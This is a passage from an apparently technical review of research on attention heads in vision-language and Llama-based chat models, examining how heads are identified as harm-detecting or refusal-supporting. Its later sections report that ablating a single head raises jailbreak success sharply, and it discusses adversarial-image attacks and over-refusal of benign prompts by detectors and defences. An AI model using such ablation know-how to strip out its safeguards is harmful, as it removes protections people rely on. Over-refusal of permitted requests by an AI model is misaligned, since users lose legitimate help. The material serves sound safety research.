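Masking the heads for one function also impaired other functions. When Jiang and colleagues masked fact-recall heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model correctly answered only 16.7% of the mathematics questions it had previously got right. They see this as evidence of a hierarchy, in which later reasoning steps depend on earlier ones. That is plausible, since applying a formula requires recalling it, but general damage to the model could also explain the drop.

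Among the 30 highest-scoring heads for each function, those for visual functions attended mostly to image tokens and those for linguistic functions mostly to text tokens, though some heads attended to both. The Qwen and InternVL models put more attention on text, while the Gemma models put more on images. These measurements are averages of attention weights, so a head with high average attention to image tokens may only be attending to a sink.

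### Heads that carry information out of a picture

**Activation patching** makes it easier to tell what a head contributes by copying internal states from one run to another. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used it to trace hazards. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. The paper compares LLaVA-1.5 with BLIP, an older model with separate cross-attention heads, which take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the image.

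In one study of BLIP and LLaVA, a head counted as "universal" if patching it had an unusually large effect on the answer in three sets of questions, about scenes, the condition of objects and facial expressions. Three of BLIP's cross-attention heads met this standard. One connects a word to the matching part of the image, one directs attention away from the matching object, and one spreads attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise absorb most of it. In LLaVA, all of the universal heads that mattered for both images and text had only this last function. These descriptions come from inspecting attention maps, so they are less certain than the patching effects. "Universal" here means important for three kinds of multiple-choice question, so a universal head could still be dormant on an essay or a piece of code.

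How far a head generalises may depend on whether it helps or hinders correct answers. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) edited single objects, attributes or relationships in photographs, and separately replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. The heads that supported correct answers tended to be the same within one type of question, such as those about attributes, but differed between types. Heads whose replacement made a wrong answer less likely generalised more broadly.

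Counting is a good test of specialisation because a researcher can change the number of objects and little else. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) patched single heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between images with different numbers of black dots in matching layouts. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 clearly affected the answer. The researchers then identified the words that each head's output makes more likely. Some heads in the middle layers attend to the dots and promote number words. Others, in later layers, attend little to the image but promote the number that the model is about to give, apparently by collecting information that earlier heads wrote to the residual stream.

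One late head wrote "1" whenever any object was present, whatever the count. It behaves like a general head on images that contain objects, and only a blank image would reveal that it has a trigger. Comparing violent and peaceful photographs would not reveal the trigger, because nearly all of them contain objects.

Some of these counting heads are also important for other tasks. Che and colleagues listed the 20 most important heads for each of several visual tasks and found that counting shared more than a third of its heads with tasks that need reasoning. The heads for recognising colours overlapped little with those for any other task.

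Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, describe heads with a broader job. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. For each head, they recorded how much attention it put on panel *k* when the question was about panel *k*, written $A_{k,k}$, and averaged over the six:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The attention on the image was deliberately not rescaled to sum to one, because rescaling would give a top score to a head that puts only a thousandth of its attention on the image, provided it distributes that thousandth perfectly. When the model described a whole strip, the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152 also moved their attention from panel to panel along with the text.

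To test whether these heads influence the description, Gandikota and Bau forced their image attention onto one chosen panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they used random heads outside the set. Guessing would give 16.7%. Forcing all 1,152 heads to attend to the chosen panel destroyed the output. In ordinary photographs, redirecting the gaze heads to one object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

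The same procedure worked in most of the models Gandikota and Bau tried, but much less well in two LLaVA models (39.0% and 35.3%) and hardly at all in Bunny-3B (8.3%). They suggest this may be because all three keep their image encoder fixed while the language model learns to use it. If they are right, not every vision-language model uses comparable heads, even for a task as basic as finding the relevant part of an image.

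Gaze heads are probably important for safety without being selective for harm. A head that brings information about a teapot from the image to the text should do the same for a weapon. Removing it could keep the model from detecting the weapon, and the model could then answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In that case, the head would be refusal-supporting.

A follow-up five months later placed gaze heads in a longer sequence. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. Patching revealed several small groups of heads that act one after another:

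1. At the word "star", 16 *binding heads* match the request against the image and write a pointer to the right panel, which records where it is but not what letter it contains.
2. At the colon where the answer begins, 16 *relay heads* copy that pointer from the word "star".
3. Also at the colon, 32 *gaze heads* use the pointer to find the panel and bring back its content.
4. In a version of the task with questions in four languages, 16 *language heads* determined the language of the answer.

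The evidence for each step is strong. When the researchers stopped the relay heads from reading the text, the model kept its correct answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. Copying the language heads' outputs from a run in another language changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases without changing the shape it named.

Of the heads in this part of the literature, the language heads come closest to being general, since every answer has to be in some language. But the experiment shows only that their output depends on the language. Patching between languages doesn't show whether their outputs are as large on English prompts as on French ones, or on computer code.

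The search method also affects which heads are found. Of the 32 gaze heads found by patching, 23 were among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had found from attention. The smaller set changed the answer on the letter task more often, in 74.0% of cases against 64.2% for the larger set. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search with drawn objects or shapes instead of letters, they found partly different heads, so the term "gaze head" may cover several more specialized kinds of head.

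In the letter task, when the researchers cut the gaze heads off from the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also picked up the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they blocked both routes. A researcher who relied on removing the gaze heads alone would have wrongly concluded that they hardly matter.

### Head Pursuit: sorting heads by the words they write

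Most of these methods start from a task, but Basile and colleagues start from vocabulary, so their method can be applied to any subject with a word list, such as colours or insults.

Their method, Head Pursuit, relies on the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and adding a token's row to the residual stream tends to make that token more likely. The rows can therefore serve as a dictionary for translating a head's output into words. Basile and colleagues run the model on *n* inputs and average the head's output over the tokens of each, which gives *n* vectors $H_1, \dots, H_n$. They then apply an algorithm from signal processing called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit:

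1. Start with the whole output as the unexplained part, so that $R_i = H_i$ for every input.
2. For each dictionary row $D_j$, add up the size of its dot products with the unexplained parts, and choose the row with the largest total, $\arg\max_j \sum_i |D_j \cdot R_i|$.
3. Add that row to the list of chosen words, and find the combination of all chosen words that comes closest to each $H_i$ by least squares.
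4. Subtract these approximations from the original outputs to get new unexplained parts, and return to step 2.

The algorithm usually runs for 50 rounds. Suppose, for example, that a head writes (3, 1) on one input and (2, 0) on another, and the dictionary has two entries, "red" at (1, 0) and "seven" at (0, 1). Adding the outputs' components along each entry gives 3 + 2 = 5 for "red" and 1 + 0 = 1 for "seven", so the algorithm picks "red". The best approximations using only "red" are (3, 0) and (2, 0), which leave (0, 1) and (0, 0) unexplained. Measured by squared length, "red" accounts for 13/14 of the output, or about 93%.

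To rank heads for a subject, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows for words about that subject and calculate the share of a head's variation that those rows explain. The example head would score 93% with a dictionary of colour words and 7% with one of number words. An older technique called the logit lens amounts to a single round on a single input, and it produced noisier lists. For the head that Head Pursuit associates with months, the logit lens's top five words included "Sunday" and "breakfast".

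The score is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the size of a head's outputs, which matters for the general label. If every output in the example were a hundredth as long, the head would still score 93%. Head Pursuit can therefore rank a nearly dormant head first.

To check that the selected heads matter, Basile and colleagues multiply the heads' outputs by −1. This changes the residual stream twice as much as setting them to zero would, because a head that would have made "red" more likely now makes it less likely. Their controls are better than most. They use ten random sets of heads, matched to the selected set by layer and sharing no heads with it. Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers affect the output more than heads in others, so an unmatched comparison might only show that the selected heads are in influential layers.

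They first applied this to country names in Mistral-7B, using trivia questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random sets of heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered scores on both groups of questions about equally, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

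The tests for colours and numbers used a LLaVA model and counted words in its photo captions. Reversing 16 colour heads cut colour words to 18% of their usual number, while reversing the median random set of heads raised them slightly, to 115%. Reversing 16 quantity heads cut quantity words to 10% of their usual number, and "Two men holding a large check" became "Man holding a check". Amplifying 32 colour heads to five times their normal strength raised colour words to 2.4 times their usual number.

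In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 colour heads left the number of colour words almost unchanged, at 106% of normal, while reversing 32 random heads cut it to 27%. The random heads produced the larger drop because reversing them cut caption quality to a quarter of its usual level, and a ruined caption contains few words of any kind, not because they were better colour heads. With eight heads, the results followed the expected pattern. Reversing the selected heads left 33% of colour words and reversing random ones left 107%, with caption quality almost intact in both cases.

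Basile and colleagues also tested LLaVA on six image-classification datasets, using the class names as the dictionary. The table gives accuracy after reversing 16 heads, as a share of the model's normal accuracy, alongside the median for the random sets.

| Image set | Content | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 0.25 | 1.00 |
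| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| RESISC45 | Aerial scenes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Related image sets shared many of their selected heads, including the two digit sets, MNIST and SVHN, and the two sets of images taken from above. Part of the overlap between the digit sets comes from the method, since both have the ten digits as classes and the search used essentially the same words for each. It is harder to explain in that way why heads selected on either digit set also caused a large drop in accuracy on traffic signs, which look quite different but often include a number. This suggests that a group of heads processes numbers wherever they appear.

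It is less clear that these heads *recognise* numbers. Basile and colleagues chose the heads because they write number words, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the class name exactly. Reversing such a head makes the model less likely to produce the word it needs, so LLaVA might still recognise a 7 but be unable to write it.

### Writing toxic words is not detecting harm

The same doubt applies more strongly to the one experiment in Head Pursuit that concerns harm. Basile and colleagues gave Mistral-7B two sets of text prompts that tend to draw offensive replies. RealToxicityPrompts contains openings of web passages for the model to continue, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity contains prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. A second language model picked out toxic words from Mistral's replies, and these words became the dictionary for selecting heads.

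Reversing the selected heads made the replies less toxic, according to a separate classifier. With 32 heads reversed, the number of toxic replies fell to 0.66 of its original level on the web passages and 0.49 on the designed prompts, compared with 1.13 and 0.95 for the median random sets. Toxic words not used to select the heads also fell, to 0.72 and 0.56 of their original level, so the heads cover more than the words on the list. Neither measure checks whether the replies still made sense, which is an important gap given what happened to the Gemma captions.

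This is good evidence that a few dozen heads help Mistral write offensive language, but it doesn't show that they respond to harmful requests. The selection never compared harmful prompts with benign ones, and the web passages came with an instruction not to say anything nice. A head that makes insults more likely whenever the context calls for rudeness would pass every test in the experiment, and it might be just as active when a novelist asks for an argument between two characters.

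Many harmful requests contain no toxic words and don't require any in the answer. Someone can ask politely how to make a dangerous substance, and a compliant answer might read like a chemistry textbook. Heads for offensive vocabulary would contribute little to that answer or to a polite refusal.

Suppressing the toxicity heads also made the output less harmful, whereas suppressing refusal-supporting heads makes it more harmful. Both kinds could end up on a list of "safety-relevant heads", and a developer who strengthened every head on that list would amplify insults as well as refusals. To find out whether a toxicity head also carries information about harmful requests, a researcher would have to record its output on politely worded dangerous questions and on harmless text full of swearing.

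## Which heads can tell harmful inputs from benign ones?

The most direct way to look for harm-informative heads is to run a model on harmful and benign inputs and compare each head's outputs. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every language-model head in vision-language models such as LLaVA. Yin and colleagues, working with text-only Llama models, scored each head along a direction fixed in advance and measured how much its scores for harmful and benign prompts overlapped. Both groups found many heads that separate the two kinds of input. These heads are harm-informative, at least on those inputs, but not necessarily harm-selective.

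### One probe per head

Zheng and colleagues read each head's output at the last position of the prompt. Their harmful inputs came from MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 unsafe questions in 13 scenarios. They used the version that pairs each question with a generated picture that has a harmful phrase printed below it. The benchmark has no benign questions, so they added 1,680 safe image-question pairs that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had generated for *The First to Know*.

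When the probes were trained on 10% of the data, more than half of the heads reached an accuracy above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of probe on each head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many of those heads stayed at chance level and the best reached 83.3%, even with four-fifths of the data used for training.

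Harm may be easier to read from a head's output than truth, but the two datasets also differ. The truthfulness data has both true and false answers to the same questions, so the subject of a question reveals little about the label. The harm data has no such pairing, so a probe can use any difference between the harmful and benign inputs, including subject matter.

A test that more than half of all heads pass is not much help in finding specialised ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut the training data step by step to 0.1% of the dataset, which they describe as two training samples. The number of heads above 80% fell quickly, but a small group stayed there. These are the heads they call "safety heads". To select them for a given model, they used this procedure:

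1. Pick one harmful and one benign example at random, and fit a probe for every head to that pair.
2. Measure each probe's accuracy on a validation set.
3. Repeat the experiment 20 times, and average the accuracy of the best *k* heads.
4. If the average exceeds a chosen threshold, keep those *k* heads. If not, add another pair of training examples and start again.

On most datasets, one or two rounds were enough to find heads with accuracy above 80%.

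Luck on the validation set can't explain the best heads' accuracy, even though they were chosen from about a thousand. A head with no information about the label would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on 400 validation examples, so the luckiest of a thousand such heads would reach only about 58%. A lucky choice of training examples is a bigger risk, because there are so few that one odd example can greatly raise or lower a probe's accuracy. The 20 repetitions address this, and the best heads' accuracy was high on average and varied little between runs.

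### What can two examples show?

A probe trained on one harmful and one benign example places its boundary midway between the two outputs, perpendicular to the line that joins them. This works for new inputs only if the difference between those two examples resembles the difference between harmful and benign inputs in general.

Suppose two heads each write a pair of numbers. The first number is 1 on harmful inputs and −1 on benign ones. The second depends on the subject, and ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 in head P but from −10 to 10 in head Q. For head Q, a researcher happens to draw a harmful example at (1, 6) and a benign one at (−1, −2). The difference is (2, 8) and the midpoint is (0, 2), so with $h$ for the first number and $t$ for the second, the probe predicts "harmful" when

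$$2h + 8(t - 2) > 0$$

A harmful input at (1, 0) gives 2 − 16 = −14, so the probe labels it benign. The probe has mostly learned to sort inputs by subject. With hundreds of examples, it would learn to ignore the second number and classify every input correctly. Head P's probe does this after training on any single pair, because the subject hardly affects the head's output.

Few-shot accuracy therefore distinguishes head P from head Q, but accuracy with plenty of data does not. A high few-shot score indicates that most of the variation in a head's output comes from the difference between harmful and benign inputs. Head P is still general as well as harm-informative, because it writes a vector of length about 1 on every input.

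Earlier work on probes supports this reading of few-shot accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an older text model, to predict first parts of speech and then random tags assigned to each word. On the lowest layer, the probes reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents the random tags better.

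They then used a measure that also counts how much data a probe needs. It gives the number of bits required to transmit all the labels to someone who has the activations and retrains a probe as the labels arrive. The real tags needed 173 kilobits and the random ones 302. Voita and Titov conclude that learning well from little data reflects how strong the regularity in the data is. (Researchers who study probes use "selectivity" for the gap in accuracy between real and random labels. In that sense, the word describes a probe and has nothing to do with whether a head is inactive on benign inputs.)

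A strong regularity does not have to involve harm. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, used a similar method for many different labels. They took 20 examples per label, averaged each head's output for each label, and assigned new inputs to the label with the closest average. Then they kept the 20 most accurate heads and let them vote. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this gave the following results:

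| Task | Accuracy when the model answers directly | Accuracy with 20 selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe (VLGuard) | 31.4% | 94.3% |
| Flower species | 83.2% | 99.6% |
| Pet breeds | 88.1% | 97.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | 66.5% | 86.7% |

*CALM* (Mehta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to audio models, including tests for spoofed recordings, and got better results by weighting the heads differently for each class. Small groups of heads can therefore often sort inputs well after a few examples. This ability alone doesn't show that the heads have a dedicated function, since heads can also sort pictures of flowers and satellite images this way.

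When Mitra and colleagues tried to detect hallucinated answers using the heads chosen for VLGuard, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 80.8% for heads chosen for hallucination detection. The heads that separate safe from unsafe inputs therefore carry some information specific to that distinction as VLGuard draws it.

### Two sets from two sources

Zheng and colleagues took their unsafe questions from one team and their safe questions from another, Zhao and colleagues, who had tried to make the two sets similar. Zhao's team first used ordinary questions from other benchmarks as the safe set, but found that this made the two sets much too easy to tell apart. They then asked GPT-4 for 200 safe questions in each of nine subjects, including finance, health and politics, and used the MM-SafetyBench procedure to turn them into images with captions.

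The safe and unsafe items still differed clearly. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell them apart using the outputs of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and serves as LLaVA's image encoder. The classifiers reached 76.8% accuracy from the image alone and 89.8% from the text alone. A classifier using LLaVA's scores for its first output token did only slightly better, at 90.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspected a bias in the dataset. The text result also fits poorly with Zheng and colleagues' statement that the safe and unsafe items differ only in their images.

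Zheng and colleagues report that a single head in LLaVA's image encoder separated the harmful and benign sets with 92.6% accuracy, well above the 80% mark, even though the encoder can't refuse anything. The head's accuracy shows that the pictures in the two sets look different, and heads in the language model receive the same visual information.

It's also debatable whether all the "unsafe" items are harmful. About a third belong to the legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decision scenarios, and the safe set covers the same four fields. A head that separates an unsafe finance question from a safe one might be responding to requests for professional advice, or to a habit of the team that wrote the question, rather than to danger.

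Together, the selected heads also carry information about an input's subject, beyond whether it is harmful. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the heads' combined outputs to distinguish 14 classes (the 13 unsafe scenarios and the safe set). Trained on 30% of the data, it reached 79.9% accuracy in LLaVA and 64.2% in MiniGPT-4. In LLaVA it was much better at identifying health consultation (an F1 score of 0.97) than fraud (0.58). Because the classifier used the heads' combined outputs, a single head among them might still resemble head P.

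### A detector and its results on new attacks

A method can work well even if nobody knows exactly what the heads respond to. Zheng and colleagues joined the outputs of the selected heads into one vector and trained a single linear probe on it. This detector runs before the model produces its first word. If it flags an input, the system adds a warning to the prompt before the model answers.

On the test portion of MM-SafetyBench, the detector lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 87.2% to 3.6%. LLaVA still answered 90.0% of benign requests, down from 94.9%. With Qwen-VL-Chat, the attack success rate fell from 91.9% to 3.5%, and the share of benign requests answered fell from 97.1% to 96.5%. AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, achieved a similar attack success rate with Qwen-VL-Chat (3.9%), but the model answered only 36.7% of benign requests. LLaVA's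 score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, barely changed with the detector, going from 31.7 to 32.2.

These results are weak evidence that the heads respond to anything beyond the quirks of one dataset, and transfer to new data is a better test. Zheng and colleagues trained a detector only on MM-SafetyBench, and it classified 88.6% of VLGuard inputs correctly, about ten percentage points below one trained on VLGuard itself. Randomly chosen heads transferred much less well. As the detector used more heads, its accuracy on MM-SafetyBench kept rising, but its accuracy on VLGuard peaked at around 16 to 40 heads and then fell. The extra heads apparently added information that was useful only on MM-SafetyBench.

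This is the study's strongest evidence that few-shot selection finds something fairly general. It still doesn't show that the heads respond to harm as such, because simple colour statistics of the images alone can separate VLGuard's labels almost perfectly, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*.

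The detector also worked on adversarial images, which are photographs with added noise that an attacker has optimised to make the model answer harmful requests. It lowered the attack success rate from 66.2% to 1.3% on the ADV-64 image set, and from 65.1% to 7.3% on ImgJP, which it had not trained on. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many benign requests the model still answered in these tests, so part of the drop could come from refusing too much. The data consists of photographs with and without the noise, so a detector could also succeed by picking up the noise.

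### Scoring heads along the refusal direction

A probe can use any direction in a head's output, which makes it sensitive to every difference between two datasets. Yin and colleagues allow much less freedom. They begin with the refusal direction $r$ at a middle layer and trace it back to the heads in that layer and below. The tracing relies on a basic fact about matrices:

$$(Wx)\cdot r = x\cdot(W^\top r)$$

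To find out how far *x* will point along $r$ after passing through the matrix *W*, one can therefore translate $r$ into the space of *x* and take the projection there. For a head, the matrix is the output matrix $W_O$, and *x* is the weighted average of value vectors, written $a$, that the head feeds into it. The head's score is

$$s = a\cdot v, \qquad v = W_O^\top r$$

If *v* is (2, −1) and the head's average is (3, 1), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. To reach the layer below, Yin and colleagues translate the direction through each head's value matrix as well, and add up the results:

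$$r^{(l-1)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_V^\top W_O^\top\, r^{(l)}$$

The method leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, as the paper acknowledges. The formula also has no term for information that passes through a layer unchanged in the residual stream. An early head can push the middle layer towards refusal by writing along $r$, with no later head involved, and its score will not include this effect. Scores for early heads are therefore harder to interpret than scores for heads near the chosen layer.

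Yin and colleagues collected scores at the end of the user's instruction, for three kinds of prompt:

- benign instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks
- harmful requests that the model refused
- the same harmful requests inside a jailbreak that succeeded

The last two form pairs, which is a strength of the design. But of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, only 378 worked on Llama-2-7B and 176 on Llama-3-8B after the model had refused the plain request. The benign prompts have no harmful partners, so the comparison between harmful and benign again uses inputs from different sources.

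### How much do two sets of scores overlap?

For each head, Yin and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the scores for each kind of prompt and calculated the area that two curves have in common. This is the **overlap coefficient**:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

The overlap between a head's curves for harmful and benign prompts is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they don't touch. A head passes the first stage if this overlap is below 0.5.

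Consider two normal curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are a distance $d$ apart, they cross halfway between the centres, and the common area consists of two equal tails:

$$\text{OVL} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the overlap is 2 × 0.159 = 0.32, and the head passes. At one standard deviation, the overlap rises to 2 × 0.309 = 0.62, and the head fails. To pass, a head needs centres more than about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

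If harmful and benign prompts are equally common, the best rule for sorting them by score has an accuracy of 1 − OVL/2, where OVL is the overlap between the two score distributions. An overlap of 0.5 means 75% accuracy, and the 80% that Zheng and colleagues required would correspond to an overlap of 0.4. The two tests are not equivalent, because a probe may search a head's whole output for the best direction, while the overlap method uses only one direction.

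The second stage compares each head's scores on plain harmful requests with its scores on successful jailbreaks. Heads whose scores overlap by more than 0.5, the same threshold as before, are **stable harm-responsive**. The others are **attack-suppressed** if their average score is lower under attack, and **attack-strengthened** if it is higher. Yin and colleagues call the attack-strengthened heads "safety-aligned", but these are not the "safety heads" that Zheng and colleagues found using a different method on different models.

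Yin and colleagues classified the 416 heads in Llama-3-8B up to the layer with the refusal direction. They found 80 stable harm-responsive heads, 21 attack-suppressed heads and 17 attack-strengthened heads. Among 480 heads in Llama-2-7B, they found 43, 20 and 19, respectively. The attack-suppressed heads were mostly in early layers and the attack-strengthened ones in middle layers.

The names "attack-suppressed" and "attack-strengthened" describe how a head's score changes without identifying the cause. Yin and colleagues divided the scores among the words of the prompt and found that both kinds of head responded about equally to the original harmful request but differently to the wording the attacker added.

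The counts depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows what happens when both stages use a different one.

| Threshold | Stable harm-responsive | Attack-suppressed | Attack-strengthened | Total passing the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 7 | 8 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 21 | 17 | 118 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 45 | 51 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 207 | 207 | 414 |

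Yin and colleagues describe the classification as stable for overlap thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Their main conclusions may well be stable over that range, but the number of attack-strengthened heads rises from 8 to 51. The total number of heads classified as responding to harm grows steadily as the threshold rises, with no gap to mark a natural boundary between them and the rest. However, 12 heads have an overlap below 0.1, and the score of any one of them would separate harmful prompts from benign ones with at least 95% accuracy.

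Small changes to the amount of smoothing matter less. When Yin and colleagues changed it by 20% in either direction, the old and new lists shared at least 80% of the heads that appeared on either. When they doubled it, the lists of attack-suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B shared only 43%. The ranking of heads by overlap hardly changed in either case, so it is more reliable than a head's category.

### Separable does not mean selective

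A head that is active on all prompts can still pass the overlap test. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 10 on benign prompts and 12 on harmful ones, the overlap is 0.32. The first stage also doesn't require harmful prompts to score higher. A head with the same standard deviation that averages 5 on benign prompts and 3 on harmful ones also has an overlap of 0.32. It would count as harm-responsive although it pushes harder towards refusal on benign prompts.

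The heat maps in the study show each head's score relative to its average on benign prompts, so that average always appears as zero. Benign prompts therefore appear in nearly uniform, neutral colours, while harmful ones show strong contrasts. This could give the impression that the heads are mostly inactive until a harmful prompt appears, but the heat maps would look the same if all the heads were highly active on benign prompts.

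Results on harder benign prompts are more informative. Yin and colleagues tested their detector with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake. The detector correctly passed 41.8% of them, more than the 32.9% that the model itself didn't refuse, but it flagged the rest as harmful. Because the detector combines many components, this result doesn't show how any single head behaves. Still, some of the components must respond to these harmless prompts much as they do to harmful ones.

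*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) comes closer to testing selectivity. It ranked the heads of vision-language models by their importance for 100 harmful requests that the model had refused, and again by their importance for 100 ordinary questions about photographs. It then removed from the first list any head that was also near the top of the second. This excludes the most obvious general heads, but the list can still include heads that fall just below the cut-off on ordinary questions, or that are active on those questions without being important for the answers.

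Heads that fail these tests are also hard to classify. In Llama-3-8B, 298 of the 416 heads had an overlap of 0.5 or more between harmful and benign prompts, as did 398 of 480 in Llama-2-7B. A high overlap doesn't show that a head is general-purpose, only that the score doesn't separate these two sets of prompts. A dormant head has a high overlap because it scores close to zero on both sets. So does a head that is active only on computer code, if neither set contains much code. Other heads with a high overlap may carry information about harm at an earlier position in the prompt, or in a direction that the score ignores.

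The choice of direction seems to make a large difference. For their detector, Yin and colleagues projected outputs on the original refusal direction instead of the traced ones, and required an overlap below 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, 1,055 components passed across all layers. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the count must include other components. Even if all 608 heads in the layers above the 416 passed, many of the 416 must have passed too, unless the count includes several hundred components of other kinds. Only 33 of the 416 have an overlap below 0.3 when projected on the traced directions. A head can therefore be "weakly discriminative" by one score and still separate harmful from benign prompts very well by another.

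## What happens when the heads are removed or altered?

A probe can't show whether the model uses a head's output, so to find which heads a refusal depends on, researchers have to change the heads and count the refusals. In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng therefore search separately for "detection heads", which are highly sensitive to harmful prompts, and "refusal heads", which make a model more likely to refuse. These correspond roughly to harm-informative and refusal-supporting heads.

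### Ships: how far does the output move?

Zhou and colleagues worked with two text-only chat models built on Llama 2, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. For a harmful query *q*, they recorded the model's output probabilities, removed one head, and recorded them again. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_w p(w \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid q)}{p_{-h}(w \mid q)}$$

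Here *w* runs over possible tokens, and $p_{-h}$ gives the model's probabilities with head *h* removed. The score is zero if removing the head leaves the probabilities unchanged, and grows the more they change. Models refuse most harmful queries in similar words, so Zhou and colleagues reason that any shift away from those words is probably a shift towards compliance.

The score can't confirm this. Suppose the intact model begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.90, "Sure" with 0.05 and "the" with 0.05. Without head X, the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Without head Y, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. Both heads score 0.9 × ln 2 + 0.05 × ln 0.1, or about 0.51, even though removing X tends to make the model comply and removing Y tends to make it produce incoherent text.

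When Zhou and colleagues removed the top-scoring head for each query and generated full answers, the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful queries rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama 2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. These are large effects given that a single head makes up only about 0.006% of Llama 2's parameters.

The head removed could differ from query to query, so this isn't quite the effect of removing one fixed head. The prompts also used a plain template instead of the chat format used in Llama 2's safety training. In the official format, the intact model answered none of the harmful queries, and removing a head could raise the rate to just over 0.3.

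Zhou and colleagues judged the answers by keywords, with extra rules that counted very short or repetitive output as harmless. These rules catch the most obviously broken models, but long, varied nonsense would still count as a successful attack. A harmful answer containing "However", which is on the keyword list, would count as a refusal. In some examples with a long system prompt about safe behaviour, the altered model repeated part of that prompt instead of refusing or answering. At least some of the lost refusals may therefore come from general damage to the model.

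### From one query to many, and from one head to a group

To find heads that matter across a whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues collected the model's last-layer activations for all the harmful queries and stacked them in a matrix with one row per query. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks such a matrix into its main patterns. The left singular vectors, the columns of a matrix *U*, record how strongly each query shows each pattern. The dataset-level score adds up the angles between the first few of these patterns before and after removal:

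$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1}\sigma_r$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the cosine of the *r*-th angle between the two sets of patterns.

For example, if two queries have activations (3, 0) and (4, 0), the single pattern has strengths (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. If removing a head changes the activations to (4, 0) and (3, 0), the strengths become (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the old and new strengths is 0.96, so the score is about 16 degrees. But if the activations become (0, 3) and (0, 4), both have rotated by 90 degrees while the strengths are still (0.6, 0.8), so the score is zero. In principle, the score could therefore miss a head whose removal turned every refusal into compliance in the same way.

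A group of heads may matter more than any one of them. Zhou and colleagues search for groups with the Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara, which is a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. For each head in the model, remove it together with the current group and compute the dataset-level score.
3. Add the head with the highest score to the group.
4. Return to step 2 until the group has the planned size, usually no more than five.

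Finding a group of three heads among 1,024 takes about 3,000 evaluations. None of them requires the model to generate a full answer, so Zhou and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 850 hours for methods that generate text after each removal.

Removing the first head that Sahara selected in Llama 2 raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on Malicious Instruct, a set of harmful queries. Removing larger groups of heads added at most another 0.09, and beyond a certain group size the rate fell again because the model began to produce nonsense. Zhou and colleagues also removed each of the 1,024 heads separately. Only a few noticeably changed the attack success rate, and the same ones stood out on two datasets.

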